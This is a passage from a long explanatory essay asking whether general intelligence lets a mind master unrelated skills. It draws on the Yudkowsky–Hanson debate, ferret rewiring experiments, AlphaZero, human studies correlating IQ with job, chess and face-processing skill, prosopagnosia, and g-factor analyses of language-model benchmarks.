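The comparison with chimpanzees mixes up what one human brain can do with what many generations have handed down. Hanson attributes most of the difference to culture. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses a similar point against people who expect AI abilities to leap suddenly because human abilities did. He argues that before culture, animals learned a great deal, but almost all of it was lost when they died. Selection adjusted the balance of inherited traits only a little in each generation. Once humans could hand down what they had learned, their abilities could grow very quickly even if individuals were only slightly cleverer than before.

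*We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls this account of evolutionary history misleading. Animals hand things down in many ways besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers inherit dams. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that it evolved repeatedly, so it would be surprising if a huge and easy gain from it had gone unused until humans appeared. Chimpanzees also have traditions that differ between groups. Humans are unusual in copying techniques so closely that each generation can improve on them instead of reinventing them.

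Many researchers assume that a genetic change set off modern human behaviour some time after 200,000 years ago, but *Culture, genes, and the human revolution* raises the possibility that cultural innovation came first and then changed human genes. If so, today's gap between humans and chimpanzees is a poor measure of how large the original mental difference was.

Culture can't be the whole explanation. In the twentieth century, psychologists raised several chimpanzees in human homes, and none of them learned to hold a conversation or read. Their surroundings were much like a human child's, so the difference must have been in the learner. Hanson's answer would be that humans are better at copying. Copying works for skills as different as tying knots and doing arithmetic, but it is different from reasoning and requires somebody to copy. A child learning to tie a knot can watch hands like her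 own, but an AI with a robot arm may have trouble finding anyone to copy, because human hands don't move like a gripper with two rubber fingers and a fully rotating wrist.

The argument's list of tasks is also somewhat biased, because humans invented sailing, smithing and chess and kept the versions they could learn. These tasks may all suit the same type of brain because they were made by people who had it. What they have in common may then be a reliance on human strengths, which an AI might not have. Physics is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because humans didn't design the things it explains, such as the orbit of Mercury.

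### Inherited eyes and hands

A person who takes up smithing can already see a hammer, pick it up and stay upright while swinging it. Chimpanzees can do most of that too. Comparing people with chimpanzees therefore shows what general intelligence adds to an animal with working eyes and hands, but not how general intelligence would perform without them, because no animal has general intelligence and lacks working eyes and hands.

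Yudkowsky is aware of this. He describes a possible mind that would be more general than a chimpanzee's but in other ways weaker than a human's, because it lacked the special support that evolution gave people for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. Apart from its weakness at outwitting people, this mind closely resembles Armstrong's AI that can't control a robot.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a similar concession. According to *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, aliens as technologically advanced as we are might be worse than humans at walking and better at swimming. The supplement's main example of human generality, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, is that people have flown faster than the peregrine falcon, which dives at 240 miles per hour, and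 gone deeper than the sperm whale. But people did both inside machines that engineers built, and no human has acquired a falcon's skill at diving, so the example doesn't show that general intelligence brings mastery of narrow skills.

A made-up example shows how much one missing ability can matter. Suppose that putting a cup on a shelf involves recognising the cup, planning a route, keeping track of progress, and adjusting the grip when the cup slips. Suppose also that the whole attempt fails if any of these fails, and that the failures are independent. An AI that gets the first three right 99% of the time each, but the grip only 20% of the time, will succeed in

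0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 19% of attempts.

If it becomes perfect at everything except the grip, it will succeed in 20% of attempts. That is an improvement, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, but hardly anyone would notice. Improving only the grip, from 20% to 90%, would raise its success rate to about 87%.

So the argument is most convincing for tasks whose subproblems the AI already handles well. In the story of the Greek, one of the shared subproblems is correcting movements from moment to moment, which an AI that has only read and written text has never practised. A better reasoner might still drop fewer cups while learning to grip them, by working out why they slip.

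### One learning algorithm or many parts

The human brain might show how much different skills have in common. If the cortex applies one learning algorithm to any input it receives, learning to use a new sense or limb might take little more than connecting it and practicing. But if evolution shaped many separate parts for separate jobs, an AI that lacks some of those parts would find it harder to learn the skills they handle.

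The best-known evidence for a single algorithm comes from ferrets. Researchers at MIT operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the cortex. The part of the cortex that usually handles sound then received signals from the eye instead. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined what developed there.

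In normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at a particular angle. Neighbouring cells mostly prefer similar angles, so they form a map, with points known as pinwheels where all the angles meet. Sharma and her colleagues found such a map in the rewired hearing region too. Its cells were about as selective as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder. It had 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre, compared with 4.5 in normal animals, and the patches of cells that preferred the same angle were larger and less regular.

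The ferrets could also use this region. Sur's laboratory trained them to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but dispute the usual interpretation. They argue that genes largely fix how the cortex is organised, and that at no age can a region take on a fundamentally new kind of computation. Destroying the rewired hearing region removed most of the ferrets' ability to detect the lights, so the region did contribute to that ability. But detecting a light is a very basic task, and the test didn't show that the animals used the new map of angles. Makin and Krakauer prefer an explanation the experimenters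 themselves had suggested, that the hearing and seeing regions already perform similar operations on whatever input they receive.

This is a reasonable objection to the idea that experience can give a piece of cortex any function, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument. If the two regions already perform similar operations, then hearing and seeing share much of their mental work. The genetic blueprint is a bigger problem for his argument. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* says the cortex starts out as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Genetic signals then mark out its regions, and nerve activity helps form the finer structures inside them. Even the rewired ferrets kept eyes that evolution had shaped to send useful signals. An AI developer who copied the common features would still need engineering or training data to make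 up for the lack of an inherited layout.

A brain with many specialised parts needn't have one for each skill. Our ancestors did no chemistry, so nobody has inherited a chemistry module. Each part may instead do one small job in many different tasks, as a carpenter's saw is used for both tables and wardrobes. The shared-subproblems argument would then still hold, but only for a mind with a fairly complete set of parts.

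Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates could change his view. The ferret experiments show what different parts of one animal's cortex have in common, so they aren't evidence of how a human brain differs from a chimpanzee's.

### The bitter lesson

For decades, AI researchers have built knowledge of each domain into some programs and let others discover it with general methods. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the general methods have won by a large margin because computing power keeps getting cheaper.

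He gives four examples. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech-recognition competition during the 1970s, entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Early vision programs looked for edges or for simple shapes like cylinders. Modern neural networks perform much better without these features and with only a few built-in assumptions.

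Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and he agrees with Hanson about this. But he concludes that researchers should stop putting those contents in by hand and build only the methods that can discover them.

The history was a bit messier than Sutton suggests. Chess programs kept using a lot of handmade chess knowledge for twenty years after 1997. Stockfish, which won a leading computer chess championship in 2016, judged positions by pawn structure, king safety, trapped pieces and many other features that people had chosen. Vision networks also still contain important assumptions, such as that a cup looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture.

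The lesson is also mainly about how researchers should spend their time. The same method can work for both speech and vision but still need an enormous amount of separate training for each.

### Three games and three training runs

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. It had no handmade features and was simpler than earlier versions, with one neural network instead of two, yet it reached a superhuman level in three days. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side of the argument with Hanson about "foom", their word for an AI suddenly becoming far more capable. Players had built up opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and the program did better without any of them. On Hanson's view, as Yudkowsky understood it, such accumulated knowledge should have been a barrier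 to progress this rapid.

Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero isn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can generate all the experience it needs. He suggested that Hanson's side could now argue that the real world has many facts that are very hard to learn, however fast an AI thinks. He thought this was a dangerous assumption to rely on, and wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

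Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that outdo people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero one more such tool and doubted that it was close to the last one needed. Programmers already have many powerful tools, he argued, and still solve most problems by combining them in complicated ways. He agreed with a commenter that it would be relevant evidence if AI systems kept becoming more capable over the long run without becoming more complex. In an earlier LessWrong thread, *AlphaGo*, someone had raised the related objection that Yudkowsky's reasoning would have applied equally well when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess.

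Hanson was right that one game reveals little about breadth. Two months later DeepMind reported results for three. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied a more general version, AlphaZero, to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. A search then plays out possible continuations, guided by the network, and arrives at improved move probabilities, π. AlphaZero plays itself in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

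l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second pushes the network towards the moves the search favoured, so the next search starts from better guesses. The last discourages extreme parameter values. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess. For each game, Silver and his colleagues changed only the rules, the encoding of the board and moves, and the amount of random exploration.

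| Game | Training time needed to overtake an earlier champion | Result of a 100-game match after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

The result surprised many people because the games are quite different. Go has simple, symmetrical rules that suit this type of network, while chess pawns move only forwards and a shogi player can return captured pieces to the board. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, calls AlphaZero the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

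AlphaZero was general only in a limited sense, however. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, each from random parameters. The chess copy couldn't play shogi, and its training didn't help the shogi copy. Each copy trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. The training times in the table are short because 5,000 specialised chips were producing games at the same time. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip.

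AlphaZero therefore supports Sutton's claim that researchers needn't design a new method for every skill. It provides very little evidence about whether a mind that has one skill can easily acquire another, because the experiment involved no transfer. If mastering chess helped with shogi, a network that already played chess should need less training to learn shogi than a fresh one, but Silver and colleagues didn't test this. The three games also had perfect rules that a computer could simulate at great speed, and nobody has such rules for a task like gripping a wet sponge with a robot hand.

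Language models fit Yudkowsky's argument more closely than DeepMind's game-playing systems do, because a single trained network performed many tasks, whereas DeepMind had needed a new network for every game. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it could also apply to GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI. A simple design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs, even without further training for each task. Yudkowsky has since written that he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity such systems needed to generalise. But GPT-3's training data included examples of many of its tasks, so some of its breadth may have come from the data.

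## Do people with high general ability master unrelated skills?

Armstrong's doubts about general intelligence began with people, who also provide most of the evidence. For more than a century, psychologists have compared general ability with skill at jobs, games and everyday perception. The two are almost always positively correlated, but usually only weakly.

### Jobs, chess and faces

A correlation measures how closely two things go together. It is 1 if people's scores on one exactly predict their scores on the other, and 0 if they don't help predict them at all. The standard figure for general ability and job performance was long 0.51, from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues cut it to 0.31 in 2022 and explained why in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023).

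If a company hires only the applicants who score highest on a test, its employees' scores will be close together, and the test will seem to predict their work less well than it would have predicted the work of everyone who applied. Researchers correct for this by raising the correlation between test scores and job performance. They usually based the size of the correction on studies that tested applicants and followed up those who were hired. But about 80% of studies tested existing employees, whom the employer had chosen largely on other grounds. Researchers raised those correlations too, although they needed little correction.

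*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) gives an even lower figure, 0.22, using only data from this century. Some psychologists consider the revisions premature and argue that not making a correction is also a subjective decision, one that lowers the estimate. Still, nobody in this dispute puts the figure near 1.

Tests of what a person already knows about the job predict performance better than tests of general ability do, with a correlation of 0.40 in Sackett and colleagues' revised list. This makes sense if much of doing a job well is specific to that job, though clever people may have picked up the knowledge more easily. Jobs also require many skills, so job performance isn't a very clean test of Armstrong's question.

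Chess skill is easier to measure, because players have numerical ratings based on their results. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) combined 19 studies with 1,779 participants. Chess skill correlated at between 0.22 and 0.25 with each of four broad abilities: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and mental speed. The average correlation was 0.24, so each ability accounts for about 6% of the variation in chess skill. Scores on full IQ tests had an average correlation of only 0.10, which could easily be chance, but that average came from just six results. One of those results came from a small group of elite young players in which those with higher IQs tended to be weaker at chess. Without that group, the average rises to 0.24.

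Chess skill correlated most strongly with numerical ability (0.35) and least with visual and spatial ability (0.13), even though chess seems to depend on seeing patterns on a board. Yudkowsky seems right here that we can't see what mental work two tasks share.

Recognising faces is closer to the image recognition in Armstrong's example. Walker, Palermo and colleagues (2023), in *The association between intelligence and face processing abilities*, combined the available studies and found that intelligence correlated modestly with face processing, at 0.26 for remembering faces (9,062 people) and 0.42 for telling faces apart (2,528 people). Some researchers have argued that face recognition has almost nothing to do with intelligence. However, the link with face memory was stronger in studies that used better intelligence tests, so poor tests may partly explain why some earlier studies found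 no link. Walker and colleagues compare face processing to reading comprehension, which is also correlated with intelligence but is a distinct ability.

Reading emotions gives a similar result. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between emotion recognition ability and intelligence* (Schlegel, Palese and colleagues, 2019) found an average correlation of 0.19 between intelligence and the ability to judge feelings from nonverbal cues, across 471 results, according to the website Clearer Thinking. Clearer Thinking's own test, in which people name the emotion in a face, had a correlation of 0.41 with verbal IQ.

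Perceptual skills also share something beyond general ability. Connolly, Young and Lewis (2019), in *Face Expression and Identity Recognition*, tested 605 people and found a correlation of 0.52 between recognising people and recognising their emotions. The correlation fell to 0.28 after they controlled for general intelligence. So one face skill predicts another fairly well, partly because both correlate with intelligence and partly because of something else they share.

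At least one perceptual skill is hard to tell apart from intelligence. *A Common Ensemble Perception Factor for Objects and Faces* describes tests in which people judged a whole group at once, such as the average expression of several faces or the average appearance of several robots. People who were good at this with faces were equally good with objects, and the ability overlapped so much with general intelligence that the statistical model failed when the researchers tried to separate them. Judging a group may draw on the same abilities as an intelligence test, although remembering a single face mostly doesn't.

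Motor skills seem to be the most independent of all. Simple ones correlate only weakly with general ability and hardly at all with one another. In 1967 John Drowatzky and Fay Zuccato gave a group of girls six tests of balance, and the highest correlation between any two was about 0.3. Short physical tests are noisy, which lowers the correlations, but someone who balances well in one position is evidently not much more likely than anyone else to balance well in another.

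### What a correlation of 0.3 amounts to

Most of these figures are near 0.3, so it is worth working out what 0.3 would mean for a very clever person. Assume that general ability and some skill both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. Someone three standard deviations above average on g is cleverer than about 99.9% of people. Her expected skill is

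0.3 × 3 = 0.9 standard deviations above average.

Her actual skill may be higher or lower, because people with the same g still differ. The standard deviation among them is

√(1 − 0.3²) ≈ 0.95.

A person with high general ability whose expected score on an unrelated skill is 0.9 standard deviations above average has about an 83% chance of being above average at it. She has about a 7% chance of being in the top 1%, because that requires a score at least 2.33 standard deviations above average, which is 1.43 above her expected score.

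She is seven times as likely as a random person to be in the top 1% at the skill, but she will probably fall far short of it. She has a 1% to 2% chance of being as exceptional at the skill as she is at reasoning.

Suppose she has ten such skills, which have nothing in common except their link with g. She can expect to be above average at about eight. The chance that she is above average at all ten is only about 15% (0.83^10), but she has a roughly even chance of being in the top 1% at one or more. A person with high general ability is therefore likely to be good at many things but mediocre or worse at something.

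These figures describe how good people are at each skill, whether or not they ever tried to learn it. A brilliant physicist who has never played chess will lose to a child of low general ability who plays every weekend. Correlations can therefore understate how much general ability would help if everyone practised equally. They can also overstate it, for example if clever children are more likely to go to schools with chess clubs.

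### Learning a skill

The psychologist Phillip Ackerman proposed in 1988 that general ability matters most when people start learning a skill. Someone learning to type first has to understand the instructions, remember where the letters are and notice mistakes, which takes a lot of reasoning and attention. With practice, the typist links each letter to a movement, and differences between learners depend more on how quickly they can match what they see to what they do. Eventually the movements become almost automatic, and the speed and precision of the fingers matter more than intelligence.

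Ackerman expected practice to make general ability less important only in tasks that stay the same. A typist can stop thinking about the keys because each one always produces the same letter. In air-traffic control, which Ackerman studied with a simulation, new combinations of aircraft keep appearing, so general ability matters for much longer.

Burgoyne and colleagues' results on chess fit this account reasonably well. Reasoning ability correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players but only 0.14 among ranked ones. The researchers suggest that experienced players may come to rely on what they have learned, but that people might not be able to do this in activities such as sight-reading music, where the notes are always new.

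The comparison has several weaknesses, as they point out. All the adults were ranked, while most of the young players were not, so age might explain the difference. Ranked players' skill was measured by their ratings, while unranked players usually took a chess test. The ranked players also differed less from one another in skill, which lowers a correlation, as hiring only the top scorers does. Studies of ordinary jobs have found that general ability predicts performance as well among experienced workers as among new ones.

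Burgoyne and colleagues also mention a 2007 study by Gobet and Campitelli, in which players who had started chess by the age of 12 had a 24% chance of reaching international level, compared with 2% for those who started later. This seems to count against the idea that clever adults can master any skill they choose. Adults reason better than 12-year-olds, so if reasoning mattered most, starting late should have been less of a handicap. Keen and talented players probably also tend to start early, which may explain part of the gap, but other research has found that late starters end up weaker even after the same amount of training.

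If controlling a robot arm resembles typing, Ackerman's account suggests that a superb reasoner would have its greatest advantage in the first few hours, because it would quickly understand what the arm was for and why a cup kept slipping. That advantage would shrink as smooth movement came to depend on practice, unless the task kept changing, as it does in a cluttered kitchen.

### Practice rarely carries over

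Teachers once defended Latin and geometry by saying that they trained the mind in general. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested that kind of idea in 1901. In one experiment, volunteers practised estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they had become much better at it, but they improved far less at estimating the areas of larger rectangles and other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share elements.

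More recent research has mostly agreed with them. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, two of Burgoyne's co-authors, have combined the results of many studies of far transfer, meaning transfer between tasks that have little in common. Children who took chess lessons improved more at mathematics and reading than children who had no lessons. But hardly any of the studies gave the other children a different new activity, so the novelty of the lessons could explain the gain. Sala and Gobet found the same pattern for music lessons and memory training. People got better at what they practised and at very similar tasks, but the benefit to unrelated abilities was about zero in the better-designed studies.

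Learning one task can help people learn a similar one. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala's review of research on experts and its lessons for AI, describes a study of children learning a musical instrument. Those who already played another instrument learned faster. The researchers thought this was partly because these children could read music without effort and were free to concentrate on the new instrument. Thorndike and Woodworth would have called reading music a common element.

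These experiments are evidence against the idea that training in one domain improves skill in another. Chess skill can still correlate with mathematical ability, because general ability probably helps people learn both. The experiments don't show whether a mind with much greater general ability would find many skills easier to learn.

Studies of training in people are also an imperfect guide to AI. A ten-year-old has already learned so much about objects, people and numbers that a few months of chess lessons can teach her hardly anything general that she doesn't know. A newly built AI may know nothing, so its early training could carry over a great deal to other skills. Even among people, longer and broader training looks more promising. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated in 2018 that each extra year of school raises IQ scores by one to five points, though psychologists disagree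 about whether schooling improves general ability or only some of the skills that the tests measure.

### What experts know

Sotala describes expertise as a stock of mental representations, which are roughly the patterns that let an expert see what a situation means and what to do about it. He retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A lieutenant took his firefighters into a house to put out a kitchen fire. Water had little effect, the room was too hot for a small fire, and it was strangely quiet. He felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out, just before the floor fell into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He had seen enough kitchen fires to notice that this one was behaving oddly, although at first he attributed his decision to extrasensory perception.

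A novice in the same kitchen would have had to reason it out. Sotala says that novices often do badly even when they reason carefully, because they don't know which facts matter. If so, an AI that reasons superbly but is new to a field starts out as a novice. It might think of the basement, but also of many other explanations, and would have no experience to help it choose among them.

People build these representations through practice with feedback, and in some occupations they get almost none. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which weather forecasters, livestock judges and test pilots perform well, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts perform badly. Weather forecasters can check a forecast the next day, but intelligence analysts may never learn whether they were right.

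This helps explain why amateurs can seem to beat experts through general ability. In the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest, the best amateurs predicted events such as missile launches and elections, mostly without any special knowledge of the countries involved. They reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret material, though Sotala warns that this figure comes from a newspaper columnist's unnamed source. One of them, Bill Flack, quickly reasoned his way into an unfamiliar subject when he had to estimate whether tests would find polonium in Yasser Arafat's remains. He read up on how long polonium stays detectable, then worked through the ways it could have got there. But experience teaches professionals little in this field, so the amateurs' success doesn't suggest that they could beat experts in fields where experience teaches more, such as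 test pilots at flying.

Research on deliberate practice seems to show that training matters and talent doesn't. Sotala notes in a footnote that this research mostly covers fields with clear goals and plenty of feedback, such as chess. Programs with no general intelligence can also master those fields, so it is perhaps unsurprising that, as he writes, "general intelligence isn't the most important thing" in them. He thinks it matters more in jobs such as management and engineering, where measures of success are less clear.

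He infers that an AI would also have to learn a large stock of patterns, but could do so much faster than people. People who learn quickly tend to have good working memory and attention, and engineers might be able to improve the equivalents in an AI. The AI also wouldn't always have to wait for real-world feedback. Chess players learn a lot by covering up a grandmaster's next move, guessing it, then checking. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, software and mathematics, and could study many examples at once.

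More ability seems to keep helping even people who already have a great deal of it. Sotala cites a long-running American study of young people, nearly all of them in the top 1% of ability. Of those in the lowest quarter of the group, 0.4% later had a permanent post at one of the top 50 universities in the United States, compared with 3% of those in the highest quarter. This is good evidence that the benefits of intelligence continue past the 99th percentile. But universities reward the kind of thinking that ability tests measure, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the same people were good at unrelated skills such as dancing.

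Sotala's case is strongest for skills that leave good records. He concedes that an AI would probably need new experiments to make progress in physics, and suggests that it might concentrate on whatever it could master fastest. Handling objects looks more like physics than chess in this respect, because an AI that predicts the next frame of a video is practising only the visible part of the skill.

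### Skills that some people never acquire

A small correlation still allows for very intelligent people who are very bad at one particular skill. Face blindness, or prosopagnosia, is severe difficulty recognising people by their faces. It can follow a brain injury, but about one person in fifty seems to have the developmental form, which begins in childhood without one. Many people with this form have normal eyesight and normal or high intelligence.

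The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who wrote bestselling books about the brain, had prosopagnosia, or face blindness. Several times he apologised for nearly bumping into a large bearded man, then realised he was looking in a mirror. He found it easier to recognise his neighbours' dogs than his neighbours. He never became skilled at recognising faces, though he understood the condition as well as almost anyone, had a strong motive to overcome it and saw thousands of faces over a long life.

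However, he managed to identify people by their glasses, eyebrows, voices or walks. This is different from learning to recognise faces, since it takes attention and fails when a friend gets new glasses or turns up somewhere unexpected. But it often works, and general intelligence presumably helps a person find and remember the clues.

Cases like this don't conflict with the correlations. If face memory correlates with intelligence at 0.26 and both follow a bell curve, then about one in 600 people as clever as the woman in the earlier example would be in the bottom 2% for remembering faces. That is rarer than in the general population, but it still leaves plenty of very clever people who can't recognise their colleagues. (Bell curves may also be a poor guide to developmental conditions, which can have causes of their own.)

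Armstrong's example was autism. He wrote in *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence* that mildly autistic people have general intelligence, but that it isn't enough to overcome their impaired social skills. The second claim is too simple. In 2019 Lucy Livingston and her colleagues studied 136 autistic adolescents. Those who came across well socially despite doing poorly on a test of working out what others were thinking tended to have higher intelligence scores, and reported more anxiety, than those who had difficulty with both. Some of them seem to have used reasoning to do what other people do without thinking, and the effort seems to have made them anxious, though a study like this can't prove which caused which.

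Autistic people also probably don't simply lack conversational skill. In a 2020 study, Catherine Crompton and her colleagues had 72 adults pass a story along chains, each person telling it to the next. Chains of autistic people preserved the details as well as chains of non-autistic people did, and mixed chains lost the most. A larger study in 2025 didn't find that greater loss in mixed chains, but autistic chains again did as well as the others. At least some of the trouble in everyday conversation may therefore come from a mismatch between two people's styles, which neither could remove alone. Some autistic people are also unusually good at noticing details and patterns, so it is more accurate to describe their abilities as uneven than to list only impairments.

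Some evidence suggests a more specific link between autistic traits and perception. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* reports on 253 people from the general community who took four tests of face processing and four of cognitive ability. Those who described more difficulty with nonverbal communication tended to do worse on the face tests, even after the researchers controlled for intelligence, according to PsyPost's *Face processing skills linked to intelligence and autistic traits study finds*. Difficulty reading faces may make nonverbal communication harder, or people who are less interested in social contact may get less practice with faces.

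Face blindness is therefore better evidence for Armstrong than autism is. It shows that a person can have high general intelligence, decades of experience and every reason to learn, and still not acquire a skill that most children have. Both examples also suggest that people can often use general intelligence to substitute for a missing skill. Whether the substitute is good enough depends on the task. Sacks could work out slowly who was at a party, but someone catching a falling cup has no time to reason.

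### What people cannot show

Almost all adults can pick up a cup, and they differ so little in this skill that a test of it would barely correlate with IQ. We can't infer from this whether a general intelligence without hands would find the task easy or hard, because correlations among people explain why some do better than others, not what they all inherited.

People born blind who later gain sight are the closest human case to a mind that can reason but has never seen. In 2011 Richard Held and his colleagues reported on five children and teenagers in India who had just had operations to treat blindness from birth. After feeling a toy-like block, they could pick it out of a pair by touch, and after seeing one, they could pick it out by sight. But when they had to pick out by sight a block they had only felt, they did little better than chance. Understanding shapes by touch didn't give them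 this skill at once, though some were much better at it within days, with no special training. But like the rewired ferrets, they had eyes and brains that evolution had shaped, which an AI with a new camera lacks.

People also have too little time to show how far general ability could take them. Someone who spends twenty years on the violin can't spend the same twenty years on surgery, so what looks like a lack of ability is partly a choice about what to practise. An AI could avoid this limit by having many copies of itself each practise a different skill, if its developers found a way to combine what the copies learned.

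Human intelligence covers a narrow range. Sotala lists some of its biological limits, including the width of the birth canal, the energy a brain uses and the speed of signals between neurons. None of these would apply to an AI in the same form. If g has a correlation of 0.3 with an unrelated skill, a mind ten standard deviations above the human average on g would be expected to score three standard deviations above average at that skill, better than all but about one person in 700. But nobody has tested such a mind, and the 0.3 figure comes only from people who already had eyes and hands.

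## In AI systems, does skill at one task predict skill at another?

The correlations between people's abilities needn't hold for machines, and for decades they didn't. Programs became very good at one task but couldn't do anything else. Many researchers hadn't expected this, because they thought some tasks were too hard for anything but a general intelligence.

### Champions with one skill

When Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, it could do nothing else. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that it couldn't recognise a chess piece or pick one up. Many people had expected mastery of chess to require general intelligence. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent.

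Kasparov thought a strange move by Deep Blue showed humanlike intelligence. According to the magazine Distillations, one of Deep Blue's engineers later revealed that the move was a glitch. The program had failed to select a best move, so a safeguard made it play one anyway.

Jeopardy! looked harder, since its clues cover all of general knowledge and often depend on puns and hints. IBM's Watson beat two champions in February 2011. *Watson and the Turing Test* (Greenspun, 2011) called the result an "apparent humiliation of the human race". In the same match, Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities.

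Armstrong wrote in *Autism, Watson, the Turing test, and General Intelligence* that earlier AI scientists would have thought winning *Jeopardy!* required general intelligence, but Watson won with a lot of data and clever algorithms. He suspected that a narrow program tuned for the purpose might even pass the Turing test. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, he argued that because researchers had made great progress on narrow tasks since 1956 and very little on general intelligence, people should think general intelligence less feasible than they did then. This second argument now looks weak because general-purpose models arrived within a decade.

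Deep Blue and Watson show that a machine can have a skill without general intelligence. Armstrong asked whether a machine with general intelligence would have the skill, and these two are not evidence on that question because they lacked general intelligence. Similarly, a pocket calculator adds without understanding anything, but that is no reason to doubt that mathematicians can add. Deep Blue and Watson do undermine one argument for a close link, that difficult skills must have a common source because each requires general intelligence.

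### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet explains such cases by saying that developers can produce skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. For example, noughts and crosses has 5,478 possible positions, and a player who follows a table of the best move for each will never lose. Nobody would call the table intelligent, and it would be useless on a board with a fourth row. A network trained on millions of exam questions may similarly answer a new one mainly because the question resembles others in the training data.

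A high score is therefore much better evidence of general ability if the developers didn't prepare for the test. Armstrong had suggested a test based on this idea in *General intelligence test* (May 2013), defining a general intelligence as one that doesn't perform stupidly in a novel environment, or has "no domains of stupidity". Testers can look for an environment in which a system does badly, even though they can't check that it does well in most environments.

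The Turing test is supposed to detect general intelligence because the judge can ask about anything. Armstrong worried that the range of likely conversations might be small enough for a program to learn from the millions of examples online. He wanted testers to test the AI on things it wasn't built for, keep the test secret, change the rules and even cheat. In an earlier post, *The flawed Turing test*, he compared this to keeping test data separate from training data in machine learning. A commenter on his proposal said that catching balls with manipulators would be huge evidence of general intelligence in an AI optimised for language.

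Other commenters objected that Armstrong hadn't defined "stupidly" and that people would fail too. One cited people who can't find a typo in a web page's code. Armstrong agreed that humans are stupid in many domains and that generality is a matter of degree. He also admitted that the test was unfair to the AI. Oliver Sacks, who couldn't recognise his own face, would fail the test if it were applied strictly. The test makes more sense as advice on how to choose tasks, with the tester counting failures instead of stopping at the first.

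### Scores that rise together

General-purpose models made it possible to ask Spearman's question about machines. Researchers can treat each model as a person and each benchmark (a standard set of questions with known answers) as a mental test, then check whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others.

In AI systems, skill at one task does predict skill at another. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. One factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, according to David Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found 75% with 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models and five benchmarks gave 90%. When people take a range of mental tests, the figure is usually 40% to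 60%.

Krakauer's five benchmarks cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming problems and advanced science. He calculates the factor as follows:

1. Rescale the scores on each benchmark so that they have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each benchmark then counts equally.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of benchmarks.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores that spreads the models out as much as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the factor, and its variance is λ₁.
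4. Divide λ₁ by the number of benchmarks, K, which is the total variance of the rescaled scores.

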